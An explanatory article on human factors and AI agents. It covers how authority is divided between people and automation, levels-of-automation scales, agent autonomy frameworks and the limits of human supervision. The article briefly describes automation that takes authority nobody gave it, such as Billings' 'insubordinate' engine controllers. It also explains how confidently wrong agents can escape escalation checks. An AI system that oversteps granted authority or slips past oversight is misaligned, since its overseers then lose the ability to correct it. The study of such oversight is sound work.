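# Who directs whom in human-AI interaction: authority and control in automated systems

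## What does it mean to be in charge of an automated system?

Automation is the use of a machine, today usually a computer, to do work that a person used to do. Few automated systems run without people. Pilots fly with autopilots, drivers sit behind steering wheels that turn by themselves, and office workers go through files that software has already sorted. Human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment fit together, took shape during the Second World War. Many cockpits, gunsights and radios of the time did not suit their operators, as the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan recounts in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020). One of the field's oldest problems is how to divide a job between a person and a machine, which means deciding who acts, who may overrule whom, and who assigns the work.

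Suppose a bank clerk has a pile of loan applications and a program that scores them. The bank could have the program recommend approval or refusal and leave the decision to the clerk. It could instead let the program decide, with each decision taking effect at five o'clock unless the clerk objects. Or it could have the program instruct the clerk to ask one applicant for two more payslips, offer another a smaller sum, or close a file by noon. The program might give every applicant the same score in all three cases, but the clerk's authority would differ.

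When the program only advises, the clerk is formally in charge. A clerk who accepts every recommendation without opening the file still has the right to decide, but in practice the program's recommendations determine what happens to the applicants. When silence counts as approval, the clerk keeps the final say, meaning the right to accept, reject or reverse a decision. But using that right takes effort, and the program's decision stands in every case the clerk does not get to. When the program gives instructions, it holds directive authority, the right to tell another party what to do rather than advise them. The clerk then decides almost nothing, despite doing most of the visible work, including making the phone calls and signing.

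The bank's managers and the firm that built the software also have control, though they are not in the room. Before the first application arrived, they decided most of what the clerk and the program would each do, even though the clerk may seem to be working that out while using the program. They can change the arrangement next month.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

"In charge" runs together several things that can come apart, and human-factors researchers have separate words for them.

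Ability is having the means or skill to notice what matters, pick a suitable action and carry it out. The means include time and tools, so a clerk who understands credit but has nine seconds for each file lacks the ability to judge the files. Authority is what a person or machine is allowed to do or decide within the system. Control is actual influence over events, so that they go the way the controlling party prefers. (A machine's "preference" is a goal that people gave it.) Responsibility is the duty to see that something goes well and to answer afterwards for how it went. What a person feels responsible for may differ from what an employer or a court holds them responsible for.

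Control requires ability and authority, but a person who has both must also act, and keep acting as the situation changes. This process is usually described as a loop in which the person perceives the situation, chooses an action, carries it out, checks the result, and adjusts. A driver who looks at a phone for four seconds breaks the loop at the first step. The driver still has the skill and authority to steer, but for those four seconds the car goes wherever the last movement of the wheel sent it.

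Authority also needs to be divided into control authority, which is permission to carry out a given share of the task, and change authority, which is permission to change how much control each party has. Airline crews separate the two. When the co-pilot is flying the aircraft, the captain assists but can take over at any time, using a fixed exchange of words so that both know who is supposed to be at the controls. The captain's right to take over comes from rank, so it applies even if the co-pilot is the better pilot in that situation. If a less experienced co-pilot causes an accident, the captain will usually be held responsible as well.

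Engineers can split authority between a driver and a car. HAVEit, a European research project on highly automated driving, built vehicles with three modes, ranging from light assistance to the car doing most of the driving. The driver could switch to any available mode. The car could propose a switch, but it could make one itself only in a few situations, such as an emergency or when the driver was drowsy.

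Suppose the bank clerk notices that the program handles self-employed applicants badly. A clerk with a veto can reverse those decisions one at a time as they come up. To stop the program from handling self-employed applicants at all, the clerk would need change authority, which banks tend to leave with managers.

A simple rule connects these concepts. Responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. For any one party and any one task:

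responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

The bank breaks the first half of the rule if it makes the clerk follow the program's instructions, forbids the clerk to alter an offer, and then docks the clerk's bonus when the borrower defaults. It breaks the second half if it gives the clerk a veto over six hundred decisions a day but shows only the score for each, because the clerk is allowed to use the veto but has no way of knowing when to use it.

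Designers sometimes break the rule on purpose. In an emergency that developed too fast for a person to react, the HAVEit car could brake by itself, but the driver kept the right to override it, despite having almost no ability left to handle the situation. The engineers knew this was inconsistent but accepted it because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to override the car.

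A more troubling case is on-the-loop control, which the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines as people overseeing a highly automated system that works too fast, or on too many cases, for any human to follow. Nobody expects them to catch an error before it happens, though they may be able to switch the system off or change its behaviour afterwards. They can therefore have full authority over the system without being able to prevent any particular mistake. If the rule is right, it is fair to hold them responsible for leaving the system running, but not for a single bad decision it made in a fraction of a second.

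The rule is a rough standard for designers, because the three quantities have no common unit. Lawyers may split the blame into percentages after an accident, but beforehand a manual or job description gives only words, and ability can change from one minute to the next. Somebody still has to judge, for example, whether nine seconds is enough to read a loan file.

### Supervising, sharing and trading

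Many people in charge of machines hardly touch them. Sheridan calls this supervisory control. A person sets the starting conditions for a computer, watches it, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer runs the moment-to-moment loop of sensing and acting. Power plants, modern aircraft and military command centres all worked this way by the early 1980s. The fullest early account is *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), a workshop report in which Sheridan and Hennessy compared the computer to "a knowledgeable human staff member".

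Sheridan took the comparison further in describing telerobots, remote machines that do simple tasks on their own while communicating with a human supervisor. The supervisor gives the robot goals and limits, typically as rules such as "if you sense this, do that". Like a boss with a subordinate, the supervisor plans the work, teaches the robot the plan, monitors how it goes, takes over when necessary and learns from the result.

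At the bank, the supervisor of this kind is probably the manager rather than the clerk. The manager writes the lending policy, lets the program apply it and reads a weekly list of odd cases. The manager approves no loans but may have more control over who gets credit than anyone else in the building, as long as he or she reads the list. Supervision removes manual work but relies more on the supervisor's judgement and, as Sheridan and Hennessy noted, leaves the system exposed to errors in that judgement.

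Supervision also leaves open how the person and the machine divide the task from one moment to the next. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, supplied the terms researchers still use. The person and the computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times.

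Researchers have studied the distinction between shared and traded control mainly in driving. With shared steering, the wheel applies gentle guiding forces that the driver can feel and either follow or resist. With traded steering, the car steers until the driver takes over. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that one car can combine sharing and trading. When the wheel guides the driver's hands and adaptive cruise control keeps the car's distance from the vehicle ahead, the driver is sharing control of the steering and trading control of the speed.

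De Winter and colleagues reserve the term "shared control" for cases in which a human and a machine act together on a task that either could, under the right conditions, do alone. People often use the term more loosely, for any system in which an imperfect machine needs a human nearby. The stricter definition excludes warnings and decision aids, which make a suggestion and leave the person to decide and act. It also excludes the computers that hold an unstable military jet steady, because no pilot could do that unaided and the jet could not fly if the computers failed. By this definition, the loan program that advises the clerk does not share control with the clerk, because it only supplies one of the things the clerk considers.

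De Winter and colleagues debated in front of students for ten years whether a driver and an automated car should share control or trade it back and forth, before writing the argument down. Abbink argues that familiar problems with automation, such as drivers who stop paying attention, come from the choice to trade control and would shrink if car and driver shared it. On this view, trading works in airliners because airlines select their pilots, train them at length and put them in pairs, and because pilots usually have more time to react than drivers, while ordinary motorists have none of these advantages. A co-author replies that traded control is the more promising route to safer roads. They end by agreeing that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones.

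That agreement is plausible, but it is supported more by argument than by measurement. De Winter and colleagues found only a few studies that had compared sharing and trading directly, while they cite a survey of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from an automated car, which involves only trading. The two camps also disagree on what to measure. An earlier critique found that shared control made driving performance only slightly better than manual driving. Defenders of shared control answered that its aim was to keep drivers involved enough to catch the machine's mistakes, not to improve performance.

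Trading control can fail at the handover, a risk that sharing control mostly avoids. If the driver believes the car is steering, and the car's software is set as though the driver were, nobody is steering. If both act as the one in control, their steering inputs conflict. This is unpleasant, but the driver can usually resolve it by taking more control, whereas a car that nobody is steering may crash. The HAVEit engineers therefore had the automation release control only after clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel and pressure on a pedal. The same failure happens in offices, where it is harder to notice. The program moves a difficult application into a queue for human review, the clerk assumes the program is still processing it, and the applicant hears nothing for a month.

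### From Fitts's list to the human in command

The question of how to divide work between people and machines is usually dated to 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that included a list of eleven comparisons between the two. According to the list, people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding fast and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, calculating and deducing, and doing many things at once. The obvious way to use the list is to give each task to whichever does it better.

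Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than many of their readers. Their report warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future" (de Winter and Dodou, 2011, *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*). Some of the list's entries are now out of date. Few people, for example, would still say that humans are better than computers at storing large amounts of information. De Winter and Dodou nonetheless defend the list as a good first approximation of what gets automated and why. Critics object to the whole idea of substituting person and machine for each other. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, writes that such lists can give engineers a reason, possibly a mistaken one, to replace the person, and that many control engineers already regard the person as a "mere disturbance" in the system. More recently,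 Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, re-examined the list in a laboratory study of a task that a person and a robot perform together.

The list compares abilities, but it does not settle who should have authority. Even if a program calculates credit risk better than any clerk, that does not establish whether it should be allowed to refuse someone a loan.

By the late 1980s, airliners could do most of their own flying, and investigators had linked several accidents to how crews and automation worked together. The American airlines' trade association complained that the industry had no scientifically based philosophy of automation. In the NASA report *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, Billings (1991) offered one. Its first principle was "The human operator must be in command."

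Billings gave two main reasons. The law makes the pilot responsible for the safety of the flight, and whoever keeps that responsibility must keep the authority to meet it, which is the first half of the consistency rule. Automation also fails, and digital equipment fails unpredictably, so someone must be able to notice the failure and continue the flight. The other principles follow from these reasons. To command, the pilot must be involved in the flight, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed. The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, so it must behave predictably. The automation should also monitor the pilot, since people make mistakes too, and each needs information about the other's intended actions.

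Billings accepted that pilots could delegate nearly all of the control and still be in command, provided they had meaningful work to do and could take the control back. He worried about automation that took authority no one had given it. Some engine controllers of the time cut an engine to idle when it ran too fast, whether or not the other engines were working, and the crew could not disable this feature. Billings called such equipment potentially "insubordinate".

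Billings was less sure how to keep a commander from becoming a figurehead. One idea was to make the automation wait for the pilot's consent, as the advisory loan program waits for the clerk's, rather than go ahead unless the pilot objected. But he admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep pilots from consenting without much thought.

His two reasons may not hold equally long, since the first depends on the law and the second, human and machine fallibility, depends on a comparison of abilities much like Fitts's. Billings made that comparison explicitly when he said that no computer in 1991 could cope with the unexpected the way an experienced crew could. As machines improve, it has to be made again for each task.

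AI agents, systems that take a series of actions toward a goal with limited step-by-step instruction, make this old vocabulary useful again because they do work that was once reserved for people. Sheridan and Hennessy held that a supervisory system could never be completely closed, since the human had to be able to set the subgoals. Sheridan, whose history of the field ends in 1985, already saw artificial intelligence researchers trying to "encroach on the human's planning role", and wondered whether deciding what is good might be the last job left to the person. By 1997 the disagreement was public. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman recalls debating Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes looked forward to software agents that would take the initiative because they knew their users' interests, while Shneiderman wanted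 software that people could understand and control.

An agent assigned to clear a bank's backlog of applications can plan its own steps, write to applicants for missing documents, pass some files to other agents, and send a clerk a list of tasks to finish by noon. A manager supervises the agent, which in turn directs the clerk. This office has a human in the loop, but knowing that helps the clerk very little. The clerk needs to know whether they can refuse the list, who can take a case back from the agent, and who will have to explain a wrongful rejection to an applicant.

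## How do scales of automation divide authority between person and machine?

The phrase "human in the loop" can describe both a clerk who checks every file and one who may object before a deadline. Human-factors researchers wanted a more exact description, and many turned to scales of automation, whose levels run from fully manual to fully automatic work. Sheridan and Verplank drew up the best-known scale in their 1978 report on underwater vehicles. They did not believe anyone could yet build a robot able to do underwater work alone, so they described intermediate arrangements in which the computer and the person each make part of a decision.

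Their table filled three pages and listed the person's functions beside the computer's, with arrows joining them. Most readers know only a condensed list from 2000, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues reprinted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011). The list below paraphrases that version.

| Step | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
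| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing one and carrying it out |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choosing from the short list and carrying it out |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking the suggestion or not, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Carries out its choice unless the person vetoes it within a limited time | Vetoing in time |
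| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when its own program calls for it | Reading whatever arrives |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The person's choice shrinks over the first five steps. At step 3 the person may never see the options the computer rejected. At step 4 they have to think of any alternative themselves, and by step 5 they can only say yes or no. The default changes between steps 5 and 6. If the person doesn't respond, nothing happens at step 5, but at step 6 the computer carries out its choice. From step 7 on, the person hears about a decision only after the fact, and from step 8 the computer need not report it unless someone asks.

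Of the bank's three arrangements, the program that recommends and leaves the clerk to decide is at step 4, the program whose decisions take effect at five o'clock is at step 6, and the program that tells the clerk which applicants to telephone has no step. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table assumes the person starts and supervises the activity, since only the person can request options and only the computer reports back. Sheridan and Verplank were describing an operator with a robot arm on the seabed, and had no reason to include a machine that directs people.

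### Consent and exception

Steps 5 and 6 are the clearest cases of what human-factors researchers call management by consent and management by exception. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after the person agrees. Under management by exception, it acts unless the person objects. The person has the final say either way, but if they are busy or distracted, work piles up under consent, while the machine's mistakes go uncorrected under exception. Which is worse depends on the job, since a loan application can usually wait until morning but a leaking pipe can't.

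Management by exception also depends on how long the person has to object. In the 1978 table, the computer at step 6 informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". In the 2000 version, the person has a "restricted time" to veto. This is a large change, because someone with only seconds to object cannot investigate first.

Labels can blur the line between approving an action and not vetoing it. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) propose two ways for uncrewed naval boats to carry out actions. In the mode for routine manoeuvres, the boat acts, then informs the operator and accepts an override if one is still physically possible. In the "human-approved" mode, for safety-critical actions, the boat acts after the operator explicitly approves or a visible countdown runs out, so silence counts as approval. This mode covers both step 5 and step 6 on Sheridan and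 Verplank's scale, but a naval officer who knew only its name could easily take it for step 5.

The designers also let planners choose between the modes before a mission and lock critical tasks into the human-approved mode, so that nobody can switch them at sea. The operator of a locked task thus has control authority but no change authority. The ten steps leave out this distinction.

### A separate level for each part of the job

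The ten steps describe a single decision, but most jobs also involve gathering information before deciding and acting afterwards. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split automation into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, so a machine can be highly automated in one and barely automated in another.

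Consider an imaginary triage tool in a hospital emergency department, where a nurse has to decide how soon each patient sees a doctor.

- **Gathering information.** The tool reads pulse, blood pressure and oxygen from the monitors and pulls up old records without anyone asking it to. The level is high, though the nurse can still look at the patient.
- **Analysing it.** The tool combines the readings into an estimate of how likely the patient is to get worse in the next few hours. The nurse sees the result and could not easily redo the calculation, so the level is high here too.
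- **Choosing an action.** The tool proposes an urgency category, which takes effect when the nurse confirms it. This is step 5.
- **Carrying it out.** The nurse finds a bed, moves the patient and fetches the doctor. The level is close to 1.

Any single number would misdescribe most of this tool. Rating the four functions separately also makes it easier to see what changes when the hospital changes the arrangement. If, at night, the proposed category took effect after two minutes unless the nurse altered it, choosing an action would move from step 5 to step 6 and the other three functions would stay the same.

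The functions are not independent, however, because the value of the nurse's final say over the category depends on the information behind it. If the tool leaves out an old note that the patient takes blood thinners, the nurse may confidently confirm the wrong category. Johnson and colleagues make the same point about the original scale. If the machine can filter the options and the person has no other way of learning what they were, it is hard to say which of them holds more power, even though fetching options seems a lesser task than choosing among them.

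A little evidence suggests that practitioners want different levels of automation for different parts of a job. Van Tuijn and colleagues built two control interfaces for the naval boats, each based on one level of an eight-level NASA scale. With the less automated interface, the system suggested tasks and the operator selected one. With the other, the system devised tasks from the operator's goals and carried them out, and the operator could intervene only after a task had begun. Two naval experts worked through a scenario that grew steadily more urgent, and they did not favour either interface throughout. The team then built a mixed version, in which the system did most of the watching and interpreting while the operator kept approval of safety-critical actions. Two further experts also favoured different levels for different stages. But four experts' opinions of prototypes cannot show that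 mixed levels lead to better decisions.

### Scales written for AI agents

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to complete one job. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang proposed a scale for such systems in 2025. Instead of numbering what the machine does, they named five roles for the user. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, illustrate the roles with the work of a government office:

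- An **operator** gives commands, and the agent does one piece of work at a time, such as finding and summarising the rules that apply to a case.
- A **collaborator** works alongside the agent. The agent drafts an assessment of a permit, and the official rewrites parts of it and hands back some of the checks.
- A **consultant** gives advice when the agent asks for it. The agent plans the review, then pauses to ask which statutes matter most.
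- An **approver** stays out of the work until a consequential step. The agent prepares the whole case file and waits for a signature before changing the official record.
- An **observer** watches while the agent does everything, and can intervene.

The roles are ordered by who does the planning. The upper steps of the 1978 scale differ mostly in what the computer reports and when, which made sense for a single action that was over once the computer had taken it. A person and an agent can usually still discuss the plan halfway through a task. The top of the new scale also leaves the person more control, since an observer can stop the agent, at least in an emergency, while the computer at step 10 of the old scale ignores the person altogether.

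Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's ability. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil turn that idea into a procedure for grading an agent on two scales. The capability level, from C1 to C5, describes what the agent could do, from a simple tool through "junior operator" and "senior operator" to something like a plant manager. The allowed level, from A1 to A5, describes what the company permits. At A1 a person calls the agent for each small task, and at A2 it only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, at A4 it pursues a goal within fixed limits without approval for each step, and at A5 it makes decisions under a policy that people have written in advance.

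The capability grade caps the allowed level. Reviewers then look for a level at or below that cap where the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the system goes back for redesign. This keeps the system's authority within its ability, as the consistency rule requires.

One of the company's agents finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues grade its ability C4 but limit its authority to A3, because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data downstream. A second system helps engineers with about 20,000 field reports a year. It could act at A3, but the company keeps it at A2 because installing the wrong equipment at the bottom of a well is hard to undo. These examples show that a company can deliberately hold an agent's authority below its ability and state why. However, they are the company's own accounts, with no comparison to show whether the lower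 settings prevented any harm.

Both of those decisions depend partly on whether someone can undo the agent's actions. In the ExxonMobil scheme, reversibility is part of the allowed level. An agent at A3 needs human approval, a way to restore the previous state, or some other means of limiting the damage. Safin and Balta argue that requiring a person's approval is a choice about autonomy, while reversibility depends on the action itself and what undoing it would cost, so approving a payment does not make it easier to recover.

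They therefore add a second scale, for what an agent can access and change. At the bottom, the agent can only work on text that someone gives it. Further up, it can use tools in a sealed environment, then read outside sources, then write drafts and pending records that are easy to undo. At the top, it can make payments and file final submissions. An agent that reads new legislation all night and posts summaries for officials can have much autonomy and still do little direct harm, because it cannot alter official records. An agent that files contracts is far more dangerous at the same level of autonomy.

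This separation seems right, though reversibility is less clear-cut than it sounds. Zheng and colleagues call the drilling agent's repairs reversible, but they also warn that the repairs could degrade data without anyone noticing, and people can't undo a mistake they don't know about.

Safin and Balta also distinguish two ways of bringing a person back into the work. At a checkpoint, the agent always stops at a fixed place in the process. With escalation, the agent stops when it determines that it should not continue, for instance because its confidence in an answer is low. Escalation saves the person time, but an agent that is confident in a wrong answer will not stop. As in step 9 of the old scale, the machine's program controls when a person hears about a case.

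### One coding agent on several scales

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a bug report. The agent plans a repair, divides it into parts, edits the files, runs the tests and saves its changes to a separate copy of the code. The changes enter the main program only if the developer approves them. Many developers work with agents in roughly this way in late 2026.

Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026) offer a further scale, designed for software work, in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*. Its five levels, AL0 to AL4, are built from four kinds of authority: to carry out a task, to break it into smaller tasks, to start new tasks, and to change who works with whom and under what rules. The last is a form of change authority, which most other scales do not cover.

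| Scale | Where the agent falls | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, for editing files | Step 7 of 10 | It makes the edits, then shows them |
| Sheridan and Verplank, for changing the main program | Step 5 of 10 | Nothing happens until the developer approves |
| Feng, McDonald and Zhang | User as approver, fourth of 5 | The developer comes in only at the consequential step |
| Hasan and colleagues | AL3, fourth of 5 | It divides the job and starts the parts itself |
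| Zheng and colleagues, allowed level | A3, third of 5 | It acts, but under supervision and reversibly |

The agent is only halfway up the old scale where it matters most, because the developer can refuse the change. It is one place from the top on the scale of user roles, because the developer took no part in the work until the end. Both placements are reasonable, since the developer has the final say over whether the repair goes in but very little say over how the agent makes it. By the time the agent asks for approval, it has decided which files to change, which tests to run and perhaps what the bug was.

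The scales do not match exactly, even when researchers try to map one onto another. Hasan and colleagues place their AL3 at about steps 6 to 7 of the old scale, where the machine acts unless stopped, or acts and then reports. Yet their definition of AL3 requires human approval for critical decisions, which is step 5. They offer the match only as a rough guide, and it probably can't be more than that, because the old scale applies to one action at a time and an agent's job involves many.

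### The case against scales

Sheridan and Verplank seem to have known this. The title of their table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and a footnote allowed for other variations. Later researchers applied the levels to whole vehicles and teams. Johnson and colleagues record Sheridan's later remark that people had taken the descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

A scale of automation can reduce many differences to one number. Kaliardos (2022), in *Enough Fluff*, a paper from the US Federal Aviation Administration, examines the levels used for cars. Driving involves at least controlling speed, steering, and responding to objects and events. Each of these has a normal mode and a backup mode, and each requires someone or something to judge whether conditions are suitable. If deciding and acting also count separately, there are 24 items to assign to the driver or the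 car, and many more ways of combining them. The standard has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At level 1 the car controls either its speed or its steering, and at level 2 it controls both, but Kaliardos finds no clear reason for choosing those combinations beyond a general progression towards more automation.

Aviation regulators do not use levels of automation when approving aircraft designs because, according to Kaliardos, the levels hide details they need. A manufacturer may have to account for hundreds of functions, and specialists examine each one together with the pilot's part in it. Some airlines tried to write levels into their procedures for using the autopilot and related systems, but many had to revise the policies to match what crews actually did. Kaliardos worries most about levels becoming requirements instead of descriptions. A committee advising on drone flights appeared to recommend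 tying pilots' qualifications to a few coarse levels of automation, even though two aircraft at the same level could require quite different things of a pilot.

A scale also leaves out most of what makes joint work go well. The description of step 6 implies that the person is watching the computer and can stop it, but Johnson and colleagues note that the original table lists no function for stopping. The table also has no place for the small courtesies of teamwork, such as a warning or a message that one party is running late. They suggest that designers list what each party depends on the other for, which gives an engineer something to build in a way that "level 6" does not. For example, a person needs the computer's reasons and some measure of its confidence to approve an action sensibly, and the computer needs to be given the limits it must work within.

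Their objection to the order of the levels is less convincing. They argue that a machine at level 6 could count as fully autonomous, because it can do all the work, or as not autonomous at all, because it works only on request. That is a good reason to avoid the word "autonomous", but the order still means something if the scale measures authority over one decision. A person has more control over an action that needs their approval than over one they have a minute to veto.

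The National Academies list the US Defense Science Board's 2012 report among works that criticised such scales as lacking scientific grounding or usefulness, fixing the division of work in advance, and treating people and machines as interchangeable. *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, an article in the trade publication EE World, reports another complaint, which the engineer David Kaber discussed in a paper on the framework. The complaint is that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Of the scales described here, only the ExxonMobil one includes some account of responsibility for each allowed level.

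### Why people keep using them

Kaber and Mica Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of what is happening, have defended the scales. As the National Academies summarise their case, levels give vague terms such as "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let researchers study systematically how automation affects the people who work with it. A system can also move between levels during the work. Designers have to decide how much to automate whether or not they describe that choice in terms of levels.

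The claim about studying effects is the most open to dispute because it depends on experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning respond to Kaber by asking whether the existing data suit decisions about complex workplaces, and why design guidance still relies on a model of "questionable predictive value".

Scales of automation are popular. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed research since 1983 on dividing work between people and machines, and 112 of the 123 sources they kept discussed levels of automation (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, 2025). They were looking for such frameworks, which may have raised the count, and wide use doesn't prove that the scales are useful. The reviewers also found that the descriptive frameworks, most of them based on levels,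 have no clear place for some features of new reactors. In many reactors, for example, the nuclear reaction slows as the fuel heats up, without any action by an operator or computer, so it doesn't fit a scale that divides every function between a person and a machine.

The better defence of these scales is that people who write rules and buy equipment need a common vocabulary. van Tuijn and colleagues intend their levels for conversations among designers, engineers, military commanders and policy-makers, few of whom will read a list of several hundred functions. They give each level a name as well as a number because a number alone can obscure what the level means, though the trouble with their "human-approved" mode suggests that a name can too.

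A contract can avoid much of this by attaching a step to a particular action. For example, "The agent may prepare payments, but must wait for a clerk's approval before sending one" applies step 5 to sending payments. A supplier can build that and an inspector can test it, whereas "The system shall operate at level 5" doesn't specify which actions need the clerk's approval.

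## What happens to people who supervise machines?

If a contract requires a clerk to approve each payment, the clerk has the authority to stop a bad one but may not notice it after approving several thousand good ones. People who supervise a machine do less of the work themselves, and researchers have argued for more than forty years over what supervisors lose as a result.

The classic paper on this question is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which discusses process plants such as chemical works and power stations. Bainbridge described designers who consider human operators unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operators, who now have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that watching the machine is close to impossible and that taking over is harder than the work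 the operators used to do.

Taking over from a machine requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, overcorrects and makes the output swing up and down. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner. They also have trouble interpreting the plant's response, because an odd reading could come from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

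Taking over also requires knowledge. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and they remember best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned from running plants by hand, which the next generation would never learn. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. Those who ran a plant manually might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but a supervisor responding to an alarm has to act without that preparation.

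Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge thought a worse problem was that the person watching the machine can be left with "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results seem acceptable, using the human judgement the company considered inadequate for the job.

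Her last irony is that the automated systems that fail least may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Bainbridge reasoned from a few studies, and mostly about plants that people had once run by hand. But others could test her predictions that supervisors would know less about a system's current state than people who operated it, cope worse when it failed, and lose skill over the years.

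### Out of the loop

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on around you well enough to act. Endsley divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and anticipating what will happen next. A driver may see brake lights ahead, realise that the traffic is stopping, and expect the van behind to come too close. To measure situation awareness, researchers often pause a simulator without warning, blank the screens and ask the person what was on them.

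The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in taking over a task that automation has been doing. According to slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, the effects include trouble detecting that a system has failed and working out what state it is in.

In 1995 Endsley and Kiris tested the idea with a navigation task. Students chose routes with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem, and the experimenters varied how much of the decision the program made. When the program failed and the students had to decide alone, those with poor situation awareness took longer. Students stayed more aware of the situation at intermediate levels of automation, where they still had a part in the choice.

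Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including lost skill and reduced feedback, and concluded that the most likely was a change from active to passive thinking. People must understand the situation before they can choose a route, but if they only have to check one, they can approve it as soon as nothing looks wrong. The experiment was limited, since a slow decision isn't necessarily a bad one and the students had no other work to do.

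The best-known accident of this kind is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in June 2009. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. Without reliable speeds the autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand while the captain rested. The speed readings were wrong for only about a minute. In that time the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for almost a minute. The crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

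Much of this matches Bainbridge's account. Airline pilots rarely flew by hand at cruising height, where small movements of the controls have large effects, and French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained for it. They also had to work out what was happening from scratch. But the design of the stall warning made things worse. The warning stopped when the measured speed dropped so low that the computers treated it as invalid, and came back when the pilot lowered the nose and the speed rose, so the correct action set off the alarm. Other crews had met the same fault in the same type of aircraft and flown on safely, so the accident shows that being out of the loop can be fatal, but not how often it is.

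### Do taller trees fall harder?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments to try to measure the trade-off. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted one system as more automated than another if the machine did more of a given function, or if it went further through the four functions from gathering information to acting. They scored each experiment from −1 (more automation consistently went with worse results) to +1 (it consistently went with better results).

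| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Wickens had named this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The finding on awareness is the least certain of the three, since five experiments found a loss, four found no difference and two found a gain.

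The penalty seemed to grow sharply when the automation went from only gathering or analysing information to also choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and her colleagues explained this much as Endsley and Kiris did, by suggesting that people who still have to choose keep up with the facts their choice depends on. If they are right, the imaginary triage tool would harm a nurse's readiness less if it estimated each patient's risk and left the nurse to pick the urgency category.

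That is useful advice for designers, but the −0.90 is less certain than it looks. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured what happened after a breakdown. The analysis also used rankings based on which differences were statistically significant, so designers can't use it to estimate how many seconds or errors an extra step of automation would add.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who had questioned the predictive value of automation scales, also objected to the choice of participants. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and those four showed little sign of the pattern. They argued that the pooled result may hold for simple tasks a student can learn in a few hours, but is not a good basis for designing a control room.

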